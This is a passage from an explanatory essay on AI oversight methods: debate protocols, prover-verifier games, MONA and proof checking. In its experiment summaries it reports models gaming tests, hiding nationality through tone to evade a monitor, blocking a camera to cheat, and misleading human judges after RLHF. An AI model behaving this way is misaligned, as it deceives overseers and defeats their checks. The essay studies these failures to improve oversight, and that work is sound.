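| 0 to 99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50 to 99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75 to 99 | 5 | 4 |
| 87 to 99 | 3 | 2 |
| 87 to 92 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 to 92 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 to 91 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each step, and finally that 91 is 7 times 13. Halving the range seven times was enough for a hundred numbers, and about 300 halvings would be enough for all numbers of up to 90 digits.

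If Alice had told the truth, the judge would have seen her survive one line of attack and would have tested one number. This would be evidence that there are 25 primes only because Bob was trying to win and would have attacked a false count, and it would not explain why there are 25. Debate therefore lets a judge check an answer without being able to follow all the reasons for it. The judge follows one branch of the argument and relies on the debaters' rivalry for the rest.

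The answer itself can be too large for the judge to take in. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters reveal only the disputed parts of a long answer, such as a hundred-page report on monetary policy. Human reading time need not be a serious limit either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) offers a proof that a judge can settle anything debate can settle by looking at only about log n bits of the debate, where n is the length of the question. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, describes earlier systems in which a judge who uses randomness inspects a constant number of bits. These results concern formally encoded debates, and a person would need more than a few bits to understand ordinary sentences.

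Debate also depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the example about primes, Bob could refute the lie only because he knew which half contained it, and he might not know that for ranges of 90-digit numbers.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics questions before judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They found that dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that their opponents could not locate, even though both sides knew the conclusion was false.

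They illustrate such obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factors can choose a number X and claim that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors that nobody knows. Dividing the ranges further only spreads the same uncertainty over more claims.

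Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks some statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and claims

- A, and
- if A, then F.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can divide each claim again in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

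An honest debater can look as bad as a dishonest one. If the argument for a true conclusion has a million steps and fails if any one of them is wrong, the dishonest debater can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, without being able to say where. The judge can't easily settle the matter by checking steps, because nearly all of the steps in a dishonest argument are correct too.

The RSA-2048 example is easier to handle than most. Barnes and Christiano accept that the honest debater might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find, so that failing to find one proves little. A commenter proposed generalizing this by holding a second debate about whether an argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and may be impossible to justify to a lay judge. The evidence from people is limited, though. The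 same commenter asked whether other experts could find the hidden flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

Obfuscated arguments greatly reduce the class of problems that debate can settle. Debate could reach PSPACE only because the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only answers to problems in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use randomness. The supporting argument then has to be short enough for a debater to write out in full.

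This excludes a lot of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by reasoning step by step from knowledge gained by seeing patterns in data. A physicist may be justifiably 90 per cent sure of an answer but unable to produce, in a reasonable time, an argument every step of which a layperson could verify. The physicist's concepts keep the reasoning short, and restating it without them makes it enormously longer. Concept mismatch therefore makes answers harder to check as well as to understand.

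### Writing the whole argument out

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation with a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which Bob does not have to search for a flaw among claims that nobody has worked through. Alice writes out her full reasoning in steps that a person could judge. Bob goes through it and points to a wrong step, and the judge rules on that step. Because Bob can see the whole argument, he needs only about as much computing time as it would take to do the work himself. The honest side wins with high probability even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

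The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but an expert cannot read every draft a model produces in training. A person would judge the same number of sentences for a ten-page contract as for a thousand-page one. The theorems also cover human judgements that vary at random.

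Checking an answer this way requires the full argument to exist in a form that people could judge, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a machine may solve a problem in a few steps of its own, while the version with steps people could judge is too long for even the machine to produce. Someone who recognises a disease at a glance would have the same trouble writing out a justification that started from single cells.

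### Making the accuser find the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to dividing claims into parts, but changed who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true, and no longer has to say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

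Alice gains points if Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are wrong in the other. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that part in the same way, his estimate is off by about 0.01. She therefore gains almost no points from a flaw that nobody can find.

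Bob could abuse this power to defeat honest arguments by doubting everything. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, for some fairly small number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that counts as effective if most published studies support it. If two thirds of the studies do, a critic has to overturn a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of those in favour, to reverse the majority. That gives ρ = 4, however many studies there are. An argument that fails if any one of its q steps fails has ρ = q. Long mathematical proofs are therefore very unstable, and they suggest handing the steps to a proof-checking program.

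Let d be the number of times the debate divides a claim. An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1).

An Alice who gives the right answer to a share a of the questions can expect, against a suitable Bob, at most

a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. Alice therefore does best by being right. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, however, the first payoff is about 0.0039. An Alice who is right 80 per cent of the time can still get 0.0031, in a game whose last round alone is worth up to 1. Training would have to pick up a difference of less than a thousandth.

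The protocol stays sound even if Alice uses an unstable argument, because Bob can still avoid losing to a false claim. But he may also defeat a true one, so the protocol protects the overseer by giving up completeness for unstable arguments.

The theorem also holds only on average over a set of questions, so it does not guarantee a correct verdict on any particular one. The computing power Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

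### How far black-box judgement can go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed some of these limits with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob can win immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive (ρ is above an agreed threshold). Otherwise, he picks one part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter most. They repeat this d times, and a person judges the last part.

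Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must not support it, so checking one of them at random exposes the lie more than a quarter of the time. If she says exactly 50 do, one false entry could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol makes her lose in that case. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise judgements and would fail if one were wrong.

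If Alice's answer is false, each run catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels, 99 parts at each level and ρ = 4, the full argument has 970,299 final claims, but each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie. So 293 runs, each with one human judgement, are enough to catch her with 99 per cent probability. Bob never has to know which part is false. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and an honest debater does best by staying honest whatever the other side does.

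Li and colleagues also show that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If every way of splitting a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each level, any such protocol needs a number of human judgements roughly proportional to ρ^d. The methods that let a single prover prove any claim in PSPACE would require something like reading the code that produces human judgements, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in some other way could lead to better protocols.

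Debate also has a drawback: it needs two equally able and properly motivated systems, at least one of which must argue for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that people can count on this, so they return to a single prover. They accept that no such proof can cover every computation that relies on human judgement, since the verifier would have to check every judgement if the result depended on all of them being right. They cover computations whose result stays the same if a small share ε of the judgements change. Of their protocols for this case, the one that needs the fewest human judgements uses a number proportional to 1/ε, but it protects only against provers with limited computing power. They also cover black boxes that follow a simple algebraic pattern, which suits a database better than a person.

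*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. However persuasive the wording, the person accepts the answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on its chance of letting a false claim through. If that limit is one in ten and the errors are independent, a false claim has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing three checks.

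### Which questions meet the assumptions

Every one of these guarantees is conditional, and many superhuman questions fail at least one condition.

| Method | What the question needs | A question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short certificate | Evidence that a computer can check quickly | Is there no cheaper roster for 300 doctors? |
| Interactive proof for PSPACE | An exact rule that does not consult human judgement | Is this contract fair to both sides? |
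| Debate with unlimited debaters | Final claims that people can judge, and an opponent who can find any flaw | Which half of this range contains a factor of RSA-2048? |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A full argument in steps people could judge, short enough to write out | Will this protein fold as predicted, if the oracle only recognises a pattern? |
| Prover-estimator debate and its successor | A division into parts that survives small errors | Is this thousand-step proof valid, if people must judge every step? |
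| One prover with a robust computation | A result that survives a small share of wrong judgements | Is this contract free of costly errors, if one comma could matter? |

All the methods need a statement precise enough to be true or false. "Which tax reform is best?" is not precise until somebody decides whose income counts and over what period. Debaters can argue about those choices, but the theorems assume that a correct answer already exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that research in this area generally places the question within the polynomial hierarchy, the series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. It argues that the theory should pay more attention to whether models can learn the right answer.

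A question is hard to divide into parts when the machine's knowledge comes from patterns. The grandmasters could learn a concept from AlphaZero's examples even though nobody could define it, so nobody could have broken "this move is strong" into claims about that concept for a judge to test. In a chess debate, the simple final step is to play the game out. A doctor who asks why one drug suits a patient has no equivalent step, although a trial on many patients might provide some evidence.

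The judge's errors must also be limited and, in protocols that rely on repetition, reasonably independent. Asking a hundred people averages out random slips but does not help if they all share a false belief. On a superhuman question, shared mistakes are likely because the judges may all lack the same concept. A hundred hunter-gatherers asked whether a fossil came from a bird's ancestor would not do much better than one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that prover-estimator debate leaves open. On the separate question of how actual models and judges perform, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier tests of several oversight methods, success fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

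Finally, somebody has to be able to check the facts the last claim depends on. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate about next decade's unemployment can expose a bad calculation or a misquoted statistic, but it may narrow to a claim about how employers will behave in five years, which nobody can observe before the judge has to decide.

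## What checkable answers cost in accuracy, and whether they protect the reader

Training a model to give checkable answers can make it less accurate. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss of accuracy, called the "legibility tax", on grade-school mathematics. It counts an answer as legible if the reader can understand it well enough to spot any mistake.

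### The legibility tax

The researchers, then at OpenAI, first trained a language model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right final answer. It became very accurate, but it also started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible. People judging the solutions under time pressure became slower and made more mistakes. They had the most trouble with problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a reader most needs to notice an error.

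To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between two models. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing power to train as the prover. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
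2. They tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky prover is meant to write wrong solutions that look right, and it got better at this. In an early round, it answered a question about leftover lemonade by speculating about why the seller had gone into business. In a later round, it wrote a clear, orderly solution to a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of paint, but it divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25. As a result, its solution had them buying four gallons instead of three and paying $100 each instead of $75.

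By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as easily as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover also solved many more problems correctly than the starting model. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) give the two accuracies as 60 and 80 per cent in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

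In the main test of human readers, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution and no scratch paper or calculator. They were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. In an earlier pilot, ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes, but they may just have been getting tired. Neither test shows whether readers with ten minutes and scratch paper would have needed the tidier solutions.

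Whether 20 points of accuracy is too much to pay depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Take the doctor with eight treatments again, where the right one has a payoff of 1. Suppose that an unrestricted oracle is right 80 per cent of the time, and that acting on a wrong answer causes a loss of L. The expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 × L. A second oracle gives checkable answers and is right only 60 per cent of the time, but the doctor spots every wrong answer and guesses among the other seven treatments. The payoff is then

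0.6 + 0.4 × 1/7 ≈ 0.66.

The less accurate oracle is better whenever L is above about 0.7. If L is 4, as in the earlier example, the unrestricted oracle has an expected payoff of zero.

This assumes the doctor catches every mistake. If L is 4 and the doctor accepts more than about a third of the wrong answers, the checkable oracle is worse than guessing without an oracle. A reader's mistakes can therefore do more harm than the tax.

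The method also worked only when the two models were suitably matched in size. With a verifier ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training became unstable, and one solution began by repeatedly promising to introduce useful notation. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poor tuning caused these problems. But if the method fails when the verifier is too weak, that is a problem for oracles, because people will not get more capable as the models do.

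Training also relied on knowing the correct answer to every problem. Nobody knows the answers to superhuman questions, so a model would have to learn to write legible answers to questions people can answer and keep doing so on questions they can't. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of problems and did not test whether legibility carries over in this way.

### Translating a finished answer

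Some of the loss in accuracy may have arisen because the prover's solution was both its working and its explanation, so training it to explain simply may also have made it reason simply. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to make the solution readable.

Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged. A translator read the problem and the solver's working and wrote a new solution, which earned a reward only if it ended with the solver's answer. As before, the translator sometimes had to play a sneaky role, arguing for a wrong answer, and a smaller model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

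When the solver was wrong, the translator had to keep the wrong answer but lost reward for making it unusually convincing. A good translator in this scheme makes the solver's right answers easy to confirm and lets the verifier reject the wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
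| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

The difference between the solver and the translated answers amounts to about one problem. On this test the tax all but disappeared.

The comparison with the older method is less convincing. In Kim and Lee's version, the prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, while the translator could read the solver's working. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the low score. They also changed several details of the prover's training and stopped it after four rounds, compared with eight for the translator. The loss of accuracy was almost 35 points in their version and about 20 in the original experiment, so some of the improvement probably comes from a weak baseline.

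The models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. More importantly for an overseer, Kim and Lee didn't run any tests with human readers. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but a shorter solution isn't always easier to check.

One of the paper's samples shows why. A library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator wrote a wordy solution that calculated 126 for the second day and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, it wrote a neat solution that listed 42 and 126 and then gave the answer as 168, without mentioning the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. Any adult can supply the missing addition, but in a harder problem the missing step might be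 the one the reader needs to see.

### When there is no short argument

Grade-school problems all have short solutions that people can follow, so if a solver reaches the answer in a bizarre way, the translator can write out the ordinary solution instead. Kim and Lee tell the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends on the final answer and the verifier's score, and neither measures whether the reasoning came from the solver. The substitution does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is true.

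Many answers to superhuman questions have a short supporting argument, whatever method the machine used to find them. Other answers may have an argument too long to read, as with the longest chess wins, or no argument that can be put into words, as when someone recognizes a face.

If a translator has to keep such an answer and still convince a verifier, training rewards it for making up a plausible argument. A weak verifier would accept the argument, leaving the reader with a false explanation of a true answer. A strong verifier would reject it, and an overseer who insists on checkable answers would then lose the solver's correct answer.

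Translation may therefore turn a loss of accuracy into a loss of coverage. Suppose that the solver is right on a share a of the questions, and that a share h of its right answers have an argument short enough for the reader to check. The overseer can then use

a × h

of the answers. For grade-school mathematics, h is close to 1. If a is 0.9 and h is 0.3, the overseer can use only 27 per cent, although the translator has changed none of the answers and a test of accuracy would show no tax. Teaching might raise h, since the grandmasters did learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples. But the result of 56.9 per cent tells us nothing about h on questions that people can't already solve.

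### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A model may fail to find a short explanation even when one exists. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used models that could write, rate and criticise answers to examine whether a model that can detect a flawed answer can also describe the flaw.

One experiment compared a model's ability to detect flaws in answers with its ability to explain them. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the experiment used two methods to choose between them. In the first, the model picks the answer it rates as less likely to contain a flaw, without giving reasons. In the second, the model criticizes each answer, a person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins. If the first method selects better answers, the model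 is detecting flaws that it fails to explain.

This detect-explain gap was positive when models summarised passages of text and when they worked on a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Like the hospital roster, 3-SAT requires finding a set of yes-or-no choices that meets every condition. The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a set of reading-comprehension questions.

The 3-SAT result is the most surprising of these. A model can show that a solution is bad by naming one condition it breaks, which anyone can then confirm. Yet the models were better at telling good solutions from bad ones than at naming a broken condition. So a model may not produce a short proof even when one exists.

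The gap did not clearly shrink as models became more capable. On summaries, it stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it seemed to grow on the reading-comprehension questions. These were 2022 models trained only to imitate human examples, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

A model can have fair grounds to suspect a summary without knowing where the mistake is, so its failure to explain the suspicion doesn't always point to a hidden reason. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a particular worker's writing style and guess that this worker's summaries tend to contain mistakes. The measurement also slightly favours explanation, because the model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in and leave the person to check it.

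Readers who had the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. They also found the planted flaw about 50 per cent more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead. But some of the extra flaws were fairly trivial, and the researchers had no independent standard for what counted as a flaw. The task took people about ten minutes at most, so the result doesn't show how much criticism would help with an answer they couldn't evaluate in a month.

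The gaps that Saunders and colleagues report imply a loss of accuracy, although they don't report the loss itself. An overseer who ignores every unexplained warning will accept some flawed answers that the model could have identified. An overseer who insists on reasons before acting on an answer can still heed an unexplained warning. Heeding it means only a second look or a delay, so the case for demanding reasons is much weaker for warnings than for recommendations.

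### Rewarding only steps that an overseer can approve

When an oracle's answer is a long plan, the overseer may want to foresee where each step leads. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a similar requirement into training in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Developers ordinarily use reinforcement learning to reward a model for its total score over a whole task. The model can then learn to take a first step that is useless or harmful in itself but makes a high score possible later, by a route that nobody foresaw. MONA rewards each step separately. In situation s, the model learns to take the action a with the highest value of

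rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. What actually happens later has no influence on the reward for this step. The model may be able to see a clever strategy that the overseer can't, but it earns nothing extra for starting one.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on the researchers' own. With MONA, the model got a lower score in training but wrote better programs.

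In another task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It wrote a more doubtful summary for an English woman than for a Welsh woman with identical finances, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored lower, roughly as well as possible without using nationality.

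The designers wanted to accept that lower score. When people restrict a model, some of the accuracy they lose may have come from methods they would have forbidden if they had known about them.

Other losses would be real. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a surprising strategy that wins is a good one. But if an economic plan gets a surprisingly high score, the machine might have found something people missed or a mistake in the scoring, and people may be unable to tell which.

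The researchers who proposed MONA give no general figure for how much it reduces performance. They also advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, on the grounds that developers could still notice and correct bad behaviour.

How much performance is lost depends on what the overseer approves. The strictest overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which limits the model to plans that people could carry out. A less strict overseer asks whether the step looks useful if the model will continue the task. This allows plans that people could recognise as good but not invent, so the model could still do better than any person. The overseer could also ask a prediction market or a team of researchers. Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing approval on what happens after the step. When they did this in the loan task, using a frozen copy of the model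 to make the decisions, the model again made hidden references to nationality.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer of the original work with an imperfect one. It used the third of the original tasks, in which a model moves around a small grid and should push one box into a hole. The model can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes.

| Training method | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
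|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | None observed | 11.9% |

The first two rows are the original researchers' published results. For the third, Heath trained the overseer on 512 examples to estimate whether a step belonged to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The fall from 99.9 to 11.9 per cent is mostly due to too little training, not to the safety measure. Heath trained the model for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a model that can't yet push one box into a hole is unlikely to have worked out how to cheat with two.

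### Becoming more convincing without becoming more correct

These losses in accuracy might be acceptable if readers who understood an answer reliably rejected it when it was false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training language models to give answers that people prefer.

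Wen and colleagues compared models before and after this training on answering questions about a long passage and on writing computer programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The training did not make the models better at either task, but it made them better at convincing people they had succeeded. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 per cent on the reading questions and by 18.3 per cent on the programs.

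Training rewarded the models for answers that looked right to people, and nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Readers could understand the answers to the reading questions, which were in ordinary language about ordinary subjects. But readers were more likely to accept a false answer after the training than before it.

Kirchner and colleagues produced an extreme version of this with a machine, the verifier, as the reader. They rewarded a prover only for getting high scores from the verifier, and continued training until fewer than one in five of its answers were right. When they retrained the verifier on these failures, later provers generally took longer to find answers that fooled it. People became no better at judging the provers' solutions, but this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

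This is a reason to doubt that people's approval of an oracle's explanations during training would be enough to make it safe. The prover-verifier game also rewards convincing answers, but it checks them against known solutions, so a convincing mistake never counts as a success for the helpful prover. Without those solutions, the reward would depend on the reader's approval, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

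Time pressure probably made readers easier to mislead in both experiments, but a skilled persuader might also sway someone with plenty of time. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The experts were doing the persuading, so the results do not show that an AI can talk specialists into false beliefs about their own subject. But they suggest that it is risky to rely on readers to resist a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion.

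### Giving the reader an opponent

In theory, debate protects the reader if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. Researchers have tested how well people do in practice.

Kirchner and colleagues summarise the main results on whether debate helps human judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading a debate did not make time-limited judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for a wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debating models could help non-expert judges even when the models' training had rewarded only persuasiveness.

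In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding one model for approval made readers easier to fool. The 2024 result is encouraging by comparison, because rewarding two opposed models for persuasion helped readers find the truth. The opponent may not fully explain the difference, since the tasks and training also differed in other ways.

All three studies mainly used questions about fictional stories. The debaters had information the judge lacked and could support their claims with quotations the judge knew were genuine. The overseer of a superhuman oracle may have access to every relevant document and still be unable to work out what follows from them, so a genuine quotation would settle much less. Kirchner and colleagues chose mathematics because the prover and the verifier see the same problem and differ only in ability.

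### Looking for rare errors

An overseer who is good at checking has to keep doing it as the oracle improves. In August, Naito (2026) argued in *Flow-by-Flow* that this work may not get lighter.

Naito describes the work of a review body with three quantities: the number of outputs V, the time L that a proper review of each one takes, and the total time C that reviewers have. Proper review of everything is possible only if

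V × L ≤ C.

Better AI lowers the share of outputs that contain an error, but it may also lead people to submit many more outputs for review. Reviewers who rarely find errors also tend to check less carefully, and they miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. If people submit V outputs, a share p of them contain an error, and reviewers catch a share d of those errors, then reviewers miss V × p × (1 − d) errors.

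Reviewers can miss more errors even when an AI becomes more accurate, if it produces more outputs and they catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose a review body receives 1,000 outputs, of which 10 per cent contain an error, and catches 80 per cent of the errors. It misses 20. If the error rate then falls to 1 per cent, but the number of outputs rises to 20,000 and the reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the errors, they miss 120.

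As answers become more accurate, finding an error takes longer, even if each check takes no more time than before. If checking an answer takes half an hour and one answer in ten is wrong, a careful reader finds an error every five hours on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, it takes 500 hours.

For the doctor, a perfect check is worth q × (L + 1/7), where q is the chance that the answer is false and L is now the loss from acting on a false answer. If one answer in a thousand is false and L is 4, the check is worth about 0.004, and the doctor can reasonably skip it. If L is 1,000, the check is worth about 1, as much as finding the right treatment. People who oversee high-stakes decisions therefore have to keep checking carefully even when almost every answer is correct, and people find it hard to stay alert when errors are so rare.

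Some evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers do worse when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if the workload keeps growing. If it grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling an otherwise fixed number of reviewers delays the overload by about 2.6 years. But Naito has not fitted the model to data, and it covers fields such as patents, court filings and peer review, where anybody can submit as much as they like. The overseer of a single oracle can avoid the overload by asking fewer questions, though they will then get less out of it.

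People could also check only the answers that are most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 750 cases to measure how much work this saves with 16 AI systems that audited patient records. One question was whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within two days of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level. To decide which verdicts a clinician should review, the researchers then looked for the rule that required the least work.

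Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach a reliability of 76 per cent, clinicians had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. The amount of checking therefore depends on how easily an overseer can tell which answers are doubtful, as well as on how many are wrong.

Chatrath and colleagues could choose a good rule because they had reference answers to compare the verdicts with. On a superhuman question, a system's confidence might be just as informative, but the overseer would have no reference answers to check that against.

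## Relying on answers without understanding why they are true

Even without reference answers, an overseer may have reason to believe an oracle if a reliable program has checked its proof, if it has been right about similar questions, or if its answers fit together where a mistaken system's would not. A checked proof makes the answer fully checkable, but an overseer who relies on a good record or consistent answers is still partly deferring, which means acting on an answer because of its source.

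### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematics as code and have a computer check every step. Most of the recent results use one called Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians later took it up. A proof passes through it in four stages:

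1. Somebody states the theorem in code, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked.
2. A person or an AI looks for a proof by any method at all.
3. Lean breaks the finished proof into elementary steps.
4. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and a few axioms. It rejects the proof if any step does not.

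The overseer therefore has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem, but not whoever found the proof. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* recommends joining mathematical oracles to theorem provers partly for this reason. A larger system could exploit flaws in a narrow oracle to give its user answers that are hard to verify and serve some hidden plan.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It classes every AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious. A malicious proof could add the theorem as an axiom, and every step would then be valid. Users guard against this by listing the axioms a proof depends on.

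People argued about proofs that no one had read in full long before AI wrote any. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing all maps to a list of well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof changed the idea of proof, because part of the evidence was a computer experiment. He imagined a Martian mathematical genius called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs but later reports only that he has verified a result and that the argument is too long to write down. In time, the other Martian mathematicians accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same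 form, although people had better evidence that computers were reliable than the Martians had about Simon.

Paul Teller replied to Thomas Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is correct, not part of what makes it correct. If he is right, any other reliable way of finding out will do. Georges Gonthier supplied one in 2005, when he completed a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant could check from beginning to end. If an oracle sends a formal proof, people don't have to take its word, as the Martians in Tymoczko's thought experiment take the word of the mathematician Simon, because the proof assistant will reject the proof if the oracle has made a mistake.

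### Seventeen million lines

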